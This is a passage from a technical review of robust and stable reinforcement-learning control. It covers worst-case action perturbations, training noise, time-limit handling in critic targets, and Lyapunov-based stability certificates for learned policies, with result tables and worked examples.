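Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, made the same comparison on simulated robots. They also developed a successor to the 2019 methods that needs no adversary network. It trains an additional critic to estimate the return under the worst errors of size ε or less:

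Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ min Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ), where |δ| ≤ ε for every motor

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy chooses there. Because the minimum appears at every step, the estimate allows for an adversary that plans ahead. The algorithm searches for the worst δ with 15 to 20 gradient steps on the critic. The actor then maximizes a weighted sum of the ordinary critic's estimate and the worst-case estimate. When the two critics' updates to the actor's weights conflict, OA-TD3, the TD3 version of the algorithm, removes the conflicting part of each update.

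They trained at least ten agents per method. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and ε was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots. The table gives average returns, and its "Adversary network" column shows the better of the two 2019 methods in each case.

| Task and error | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | Adversary network | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, none | 5,548 | 5,330 | 705 | 6,228 |
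| Ant, random | 5,447 | 4,766 | 439 | 5,793 |
| Ant, worst-case | 719 | 2,130 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2D, none | 3,953 | 3,830 | 2,616 | 4,725 |
| Walker2D, random | 3,925 | 3,790 | 2,571 | 4,713 |
| Walker2D, worst-case | 740 | 1,064 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, none | 3,155 | 2,887 | 2,865 | 3,618 |
| Hopper, random | 2,145 | 2,814 | 2,830 | 3,433 |
| Hopper, worst-case | 621 | 778 | 806 | 914 |
| Half-Cheetah, none | 9,745 | 11,167 | 1,461 | 12,088 |
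| Half-Cheetah, random | 8,985 | 10,485 | 1,390 | 11,036 |
| Half-Cheetah, worst-case | 2,941 | 2,902 | 676 | 3,228 |

Random errors lowered the return of ordinary TD3 by at most 8 percent on three of the robots and by about a third on Hopper. Worst-case errors within the same limit lowered it by 70 to 87 percent. Most of this difference comes from the direction and timing of the errors, not their size. When Nie and colleagues gave every motor on Ant an error of the full size ε in a random direction, TD3 averaged a return of 4,656, compared with 719 when the adversary chose the errors.

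A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore have almost no protection against a systematic fault. But a real motor's errors are not the most harmful ones possible at every moment. The worst-case score is more relevant when someone might tamper with the commands, or when nobody knows what kind of error to expect.

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every row, but its protection against the worst case is limited. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, its worst-case lead over TD3 is clear only on Ant. On Half-Cheetah it lost 73 percent of its return, slightly more than TD3's 70 percent. It did much better against an adversary that minimizes the ordinary critic's estimate and so ignores its own later interference. In that test OA-TD3 averaged 4,006 on Walker2D, compared with 1,938 for TD3, and was also clearly ahead on the other three robots.

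Even the strongest adversary in these tests only approximates the worst case. Nie and colleagues trained a separate critic to guide it against each policy, and a better critic or a more thorough search might find more damaging errors.

### Performance without noise

Robustness training usually aims to improve results under disturbance while giving up some performance in normal conditions. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, measured this trade-off by adding the blending adversary to SAC. With α = 0.01, the return in normal conditions was about the same as without an adversary. With α = 0.2, it fell considerably on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, but on most tasks the policies kept a larger share of their return when the robot's mass changed. Between these values, the return generally fell as α increased, but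 not steadily, so finding a good setting can take many training runs.

Their own method starts with a strength of 0.1 and adjusts it during training, based on how far the adversary's action is from the policy's. Over five seeds on four tasks, it came close to ordinary SAC in normal conditions. It outperformed both SAC and the fixed-strength adversary over a grid of 121 combinations of mass and friction. These tests changed the robot and its surroundings but not its actuators, so they show that training against bad actions can help with other kinds of error.

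Random noise can also make training harder. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a method that combines a main policy with a recovery policy, retraining it on Half-Cheetah with Gaussian noise added to every action. Each result is an average over training runs, with ten seeds for noise levels up to 0.10.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
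| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The drop at 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was 1,062 without noise. At 0.10 the loss is clear, and at 0.20 the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's actions. These figures don't separate the loss due to poorer learning from the loss due to acting through a noisier actuator.

Nie and colleagues report better performance in normal conditions rather than a trade-off, with OA-TD3's returns 12 to 24 percent higher than TD3's. Returns for a version based on PPO were 6 to 9 percent higher than for ordinary PPO on three robots, but each difference is within the reported uncertainty. Nie and colleagues tuned ε and the weighting of the two critics for each task but left TD3 mostly at its default settings, which gave their method an advantage.

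OA-TD3's improvement over TD3 without noise depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between its critics. When it didn't resolve them, it averaged 5,587 on Ant and 3,073 on Hopper, about the same as TD3. The additional critic may also help by making the actor more cautious about overestimated actions, much as TD3's second critic does. Training OA-TD3 on Walker2D took 5.4 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for TD3 over the same number of steps, but OA-TD3 reached TD3's final performance in half the steps, after 2.7 hours.

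The 2019 methods look much worse in this comparison than in the original paper. Without noise, the better of the two scored 9 percent below TD3 on Hopper, 34 percent below on Walker2D and about 85 percent below on the other two robots. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, and those settings may not carry over well to the other robots. They also compared their methods with DDPG, a weaker baseline than TD3, which could explain part of the change. Whether robustness training improves ordinary performance seems to depend at least as much on the algorithm and its tuning as on the principle.

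Noise in training can also help when a policy has to work with a different number of actuators. In *CINOC*, Zanotta, Roy Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to control many actuators spread over a physical system, such as a heated plate or a turbulent flow. The network computes each actuator's command from measurements around that actuator. Training works backward through the simulator's equations to calculate how each weight affects the outcome, rather than relying on trial and error.

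One study tested the effect of noise on policies controlling the Fisher-KPP equation, which describes how a population grows and spreads. The policies had to move actuators to bring the density to a target pattern. Some were trained with Gaussian noise on the actuators, the sensors or both, and others without noise. Those trained without noise did much worse when the number of actuators rose to 100, several times as many as in training. With 100 actuators, training with sensor noise reduced the error by up to a factor of ten, and it helped even when the test had no noise.

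With M actuators, each should push about 1/M as hard to keep the total force the same. The sum of their squared efforts, M × (1/M)² or 1/M, should therefore fall as actuators are added. A policy trained with noise of standard deviation 0.02 on the actuators and 0.01 on the sensors followed this pattern more closely at large M than a policy trained without noise, which made the actuators push too hard. Zanotta and colleagues suggest that each actuator was overcorrecting for what its neighbors did, which led to oscillations. Each actuator experiences its neighbors' pushes as a disturbance, so training with noise plausibly prepares it for a larger group. However, Zanotta and colleagues found the clearest gains from sensor noise, and the policy in the effort comparison was trained with both kinds, so how much the actuator noise contributed is unclear.

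## Controllers run for longer than they were trained

Training episodes usually last a few hundred or a few thousand steps, but many controllers have to run for days. A policy that looks reliable for the length of an episode can fail later because small deviations grow slowly or because every step has a small risk of failure.

Suppose a pole leans by 0.001 degrees and the lean grows by 1 percent per step under the learned policy (a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.01). When the cart-pole test ends after 500 steps, the lean is still only 0.14 degrees, and the policy earns the full score. If the run continued, the pole would pass the 12-degree limit at step 944. Repeating the 500-step test from a thousand equally small leans would not reveal this failure, because every run would earn the full score.

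Repeated short tests are more useful when the risk of failure is the same at every step. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, 90 percent of rollouts survive 1,000 steps, but only 37 percent survive 10,000. Ten rollouts of 1,000 steps have the same 63 percent chance of including a failure as one rollout of 10,000 steps.

Longer runs can reveal slower growth in a deviation, but a run of any fixed length will miss growth that is slow enough. Zeng and Graham's longer test lasted 1,000 actions, compared with 400 in training. A deviation that grows 1 percent per step increases 54-fold in 400 steps and 21,000-fold in 1,000. At 0.1 percent per step, it grows less than threefold in 1,000 steps.

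### How time limits affect training

A cart-pole episode ends when the pole leans too far, and then no more rewards can follow. It also ends after 500 steps, but in that case the pole is still upright and could have gone on earning rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the critic's learning target should reflect this difference when the goal is to keep going indefinitely:

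target = r, if the task itself has ended

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V is the critic's estimate of the return from a state. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a policy that never fails has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, in every state. The correct target at the time limit is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending uses a target of 1, as if the pole had just fallen.

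The policy usually doesn't know how much time is left, so the critic receives both kinds of target for states that look the same, and its estimate ends up in between. If all upright states look alike and every episode lasts T steps, the estimate satisfies

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V

This gives 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 steps and 34 for 50 steps. The error does harm when it differs between states, for example because a robot reaches certain speeds only late in an episode. An error of the same size in every state would not change which action looks best.

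Pardo and colleagues changed PPO to use the correct target and trained it with ten seeds per task. On Hopper and Walker2D, training episodes lasted 300 steps and test episodes up to a million. The modified version scored significantly higher than ordinary PPO. However, the test score was a discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.99, so steps after the first 1,000 contribute only about 0.004 percent of the possible total, and a robot that fell at that point would have scored almost the same as one that never fell. More direct evidence comes from an agent that trained on 200-step Hopper episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

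In another task, a ball has to push a cube to a target, which moves to a new random position once the cube reaches it. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the modified agent reached far more targets than ordinary PPO. The score is the number of targets reached, so late ones count as much as early ones.

A small gridworld shows how an agent can learn long-term behavior from short episodes. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracts a point, and every episode ends after at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending headed for the closer of the two corners. With the correct target, the agent always headed for the 50-point corner, because the estimate for each cell builds on the estimates for its neighbors.

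For tasks that really end at a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the policy the remaining time as an input. When they did this on Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports real endings and time limits as different signals, which its predecessor did not clearly do. In their example, a race car would crash just after the finish line. The crash doesn't matter if the race really ends at the line, but it does if only the simulation stops there. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the critic's estimate at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that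 reuse stored experience, such as SAC.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also proposes letting training rollouts continue past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards still missing after n extra steps total at most 0.99ⁿ/0.01, which falls below 1 after 459 extra steps.

A policy trained with the correct target can still be unstable. The target depends on the critic's estimate for the last state, which may be wrong if training never visits the states that would come next. If a lean takes 900 steps to become dangerous, a 200-step episode can reach the dangerous states only if it starts with the pole already leaning. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states.

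Discounting can also make an unstable controller optimal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the example x′ = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u². With a discount factor of γ = 0.3, the optimal controller is u = −0.92x, and deviations grow by 8 percent per step. The optimal controller is stable only if γ is above 1/3. At the usual γ = 0.99, it is stable and shrinks each deviation to 39 percent of its size in one step, but the threshold depends on the system and the cost.

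### Policies that became unstable after the training horizon

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran policies well past their training horizon on two linear systems. They started with a conventional controller that already stabilized each system, and trained a neural network to improve on it by adding a correction to its commands. They calculated the training gradients directly through the simulator's equations, which avoids much of the randomness of ordinary reinforcement learning.

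One system was Doyle's unstable two-variable example, whose optimal controller has almost no margin for actuator error. Training rollouts lasted 100 simulated seconds, or 10,000 steps. Over that time, two saved versions of a policy, from epochs 1,500 and 4,000, did better than the conventional controller, but both became unstable in longer rollouts.

On this system, the best controller is close to the boundary between stable and unstable ones, so a small change in the weights can make it unstable. The training cost may barely change when this happens. If deviations grow by 0.01 percent per step, they become 2.7 times as large in 10,000 steps but about 22,000 times as large in 100,000.

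The other system was a linear model of a cart-pole with a 10-meter pole weighing between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. For this system, Barbara and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier readings, on batches of 64 randomly chosen pole masses. With a light pole, the cart and pole moved almost as they did under a stable controller until the training horizon, then quickly diverged. In tests eight times as long as the training horizon, the LSTM did well at most masses but was unstable at the lightest ones.

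LSTMs that worked without a conventional controller did not reliably learn to stabilize the system, and even those that did well during training became unstable in longer runs. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training rollouts, other algorithms or more tuning might have produced stable LSTMs. Their long rollouts show only particular policies, so they do not give a failure rate over all seeds.

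### A design that is stable for any weights

Barbara and colleagues prevent this instability by giving the network only the difference between each actual sensor reading and the reading predicted by an observer, such as a Kalman filter. They call this difference a surprise. They named the design after the Youla parameterization, a method from the 1970s for describing all the linear controllers that stabilize a linear system.

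A system with one variable shows why this works. The first equation below describes the system and the second the observer:

x′ = 1.1x + u

x̂′ = 1.1x̂ + u + 0.6(x − x̂)

Let e = x − x̂ be the surprise. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives e′ = 0.5e. The command u has canceled out, so the surprise halves at every step whatever the network does. Now let the conventional controller command −0.6x̂ and let the network add qe, where q is its trainable weight. The system then follows

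x′ = 0.5x + (0.6 + q)e

Because e shrinks to zero, x also shrinks to zero for any value of q. If the network instead reacted to x, and the conventional controller commanded −0.6x, then x′ would equal (0.5 + q)x. With q = 0.51, deviations would grow by 1 percent per step.

A stable loop can still perform badly. If x starts at 1, x̂ at 0 and q is 100, the deviation jumps to 101 after one step and takes 12 steps to fall below 1.

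If a network has memory, that memory could also grow without limit even when its inputs are small. Barbara and colleagues therefore use a recurrent equilibrium network, or REN. If two copies of a REN start with different memories and receive the same inputs, their memories always converge. If the memory were a single number m, the rule m′ = tanh(θ)m + input would achieve this, because tanh(θ) is between −1 and 1 for any θ. In a REN, fixed formulas turn any list of trainable numbers into weights that guarantee convergence, so ordinary gradient training can change those numbers freely.

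As long as its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees a stable loop for every training run, because it doesn't depend on the seed, the data, the reward or the length of training. The guarantee holds even for an untrained network, though performance can still differ between runs. For a linear system with an accurate model, the design also doesn't exclude any controller that meets the paper's definition of stability.

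Barbara and colleagues also tested the design on a nonlinear system with three variables, using a cost that depended only on the size of the commands and so did not encourage stability. Sending no commands would have minimized the cost but left the system unstable. Over ten seeds, training reduced the cost well below that of the conventional controller, and the trained policy they show kept the system stable.

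### What the guarantee assumes

This design needs a controller that already stabilizes the system and an observer that reproduces the system exactly when nothing disturbs it. Errors in the observer's initial estimate must also die out over time. Such an observer requires an exact model of the undisturbed system, and many people use reinforcement learning because they don't have one.

In a nonlinear system, the command may no longer cancel out of the surprise. Barbara and colleagues give a counterexample, containing the term 0.5|x|, in which rollouts from two starting states stayed bounded but never converged under a constant disturbance of 2. For nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances, they prove only that the distance between such rollouts eventually stays within a bound proportional to the largest disturbance.

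An error in the model also creates a feedback loop between the network's commands and the surprises it receives. The loop remains stable if the combined amplification around it is less than 1. For example, if an extra command of size 1 changes the surprise by at most 0.5, the loop is stable if the network amplifies surprises less than twofold.

On the cart-pole, Barbara and colleagues calculated such a limit for the whole range of masses, allowing stronger reactions at some frequencies than at others. The resulting policies stayed stable in long rollouts at every mass tested and performed only slightly worse than conventional controllers designed for the exact mass. When they applied the same kind of limit to a network that received the readings instead of the surprises, performance dropped sharply, because the readings respond much more strongly to commands and the limit had to be much tighter.

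The guarantee would not cover a pole lighter than 0.14 kilograms. The model is also linear, so it does not include the end of the track or the angle beyond which the cart can't keep the pole from falling.

### Certificates for one trained policy

Most trained policies do not have this structure, but it may be possible to prove afterward that one of them is stable. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, V. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step the policy takes:

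V(x′) < V(x)

With a proof of this kind, checking single steps is enough to cover rollouts of any length. If V falls by at least 1 percent at each step from every state in a region, and no step leaves the region, then after 1,000 steps V is at most about 0.004 percent of its starting value and still falling. The region is usually the set of all states where V is below some value ρ, because a rollout could leave that set only if V increased. Starting states outside the region may also lead to the target, but the certificate does not cover them.

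A suitable V can be hard to find, because a stable system may move away from its target before it returns. For example, the stable system with next state p′ = 2v and v′ = 0.2p moves from p = 0 and v = 1 to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.4). The function V = p² + v² rises from 1 to 4 before falling to 0.16, so it is not a Lyapunov function for this system.

Long and colleagues use a generalized condition that looks M steps ahead:

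(1/M) Σᵢ σᵢV(xᵢ) < V(x)

Here xᵢ is the state after i steps, and the weights σᵢ are zero or positive and average at least 1. In the example, two steps with weights of 0.4 and 1.6 give (0.4 × 4 + 1.6 × 0.16)/2 = 0.93, which is below the starting value of 1. The condition also holds from every other state except the target. It guarantees that at least one of the next M values of V is lower than the current one. The same argument then applies from the state with that lower value, so V keeps reaching new lows and the system approaches its target.

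A policy can be stable even when a method fails to certify it. For x′ = 2x + u, the optimal controller is stable for discount factors above 1/3, but an earlier one-step method could certify it only above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowered that threshold to 0.62, and looking further ahead brought it closer to 1/3.

Long and colleagues then applied the method to policies that PPO, SAC and TD-MPC had already learned. They started V from each algorithm's own estimate of future reward, and trained one network to correct it and another to choose the weights. They looked 15 steps ahead for a pendulum whose weak motor has to swing it back and forth to get it upright, and 20 steps ahead for swinging up a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole.

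These checks are strong evidence but not a proof. Even if a million samples contain no violation, the condition could still fail in up to about 3 states per million, at 95 percent confidence, and a rollout might return to those states repeatedly. Long and colleagues also left out a small region around the target, because trained policies often settle near it rather than exactly on it.

For a formal proof, they trained much smaller controllers together with their Lyapunov functions. A verification program then calculated guaranteed limits on the networks' outputs over whole ranges of states instead of at single points. The table shows how much of the search domain the certified region covered, calculated from the volumes they report:

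| System | One step ahead | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.4% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Vehicle following a path | 60.6% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Looking further ahead more than doubled the certified region for the pendulum but made little difference for the other two systems. It also slowed verification. With more than one step of lookahead, a rollout can leave the certified region before returning, which would matter if there were an obstacle just outside.

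Formal verification is still limited to small systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, November 2026) demonstrates a new method on a pendulum and a path-following task. Its networks are positive away from the target by design, which leaves fewer conditions to verify, and the method can enlarge the certified region without retraining. Long and colleagues say they have not yet applied their method to systems as complex as humanoid robots.

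### Learning a certificate during training

A Lyapunov function can also guide training without a formal proof. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, add one to SAC:

1. Store sequences of up to 20 consecutive steps.
2. Label each later state according to whether the deviation has shrunk fast enough. After ten steps, for example, it must be at most 63 percent of its original size.
3. Train a network V to fall by at least 15 percent per step on the good examples and more slowly, or not at all, on the bad ones.
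4. Train the policy on SAC's usual objective plus a bonus for actions that make V fall faster than required.

Zhang and colleagues trained five agents per method on each task, chose the one with the highest reward and tested it from 100 starting states for about 1,000 steps. LAC is an earlier method that also learns a Lyapunov function, but from single steps. The table shows how often the deviation came within 0.01 of zero:

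| Task | MSACL | SAC | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 98% | 74% | 78% |
| Ducted fan | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Two-link arm | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 85% | 17% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% |

MSACL did at least as well as the others on every task, but each figure describes only the best of five agents, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. A controller that comes within a certain distance also may not stay there. The LAC quadrotor came within 0.2 of its path in every test, after 472 steps on average, but stayed there for only about 21 steps. The MSACL quadrotor was within 0.01 for about 620 of the 950 steps after it first got that close, though it stayed within 0.05 almost all the time.

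The quadrotor needed the longer sequences. Agents trained on sequences of one or five steps never came within 0.2 of the path. Those trained on ten steps came within 0.05 but not 0.01, and those trained on 15 or 20 came within 0.01 every time. Longer sequences did not help on the ducted fan, where the success rate was 100 percent with ten steps and 95 percent with 20.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method does not formally guarantee stability. The learned V is an approximation based on the states visited during training, and they plan to combine the method with formal verification.

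### Performance, model error and noise

Even a policy that has been formally proven stable can perform poorly, for example by wasting energy or taking a long time to reach its target.

The proof also applies only to a model of the machine. In a quadrotor benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network approximates the equations of motion so that the verification program has to handle only one simple kind of nonlinearity. A successful proof would show that the controller stabilizes this approximation, but it would take a further argument to show that it stabilizes a real quadrotor.

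A certificate can tolerate more model error when V falls faster. Suppose V falls by 2 percent per step in the model, but the real system's next V is 3 percent higher than the model predicts. Since 0.98 × 1.03 is about 1.009, V could then grow by almost 1 percent per step. It therefore helps to require a minimum rate of decrease, not just any decrease.

Noise can bring back a constant risk of failure even when the model is exact. For the system x′ = 0.5x, which halves its deviation at each step, V = x² proves stability from every starting state without noise. But motor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes the deviation past 0.5 in about 15 steps per million, or about once every 22 minutes at 50 steps per second. If the machine fails at a deviation of 0.5, it will probably not last an hour, but a 500-step test starting near the target would show a failure less than 1 percent of the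 time.
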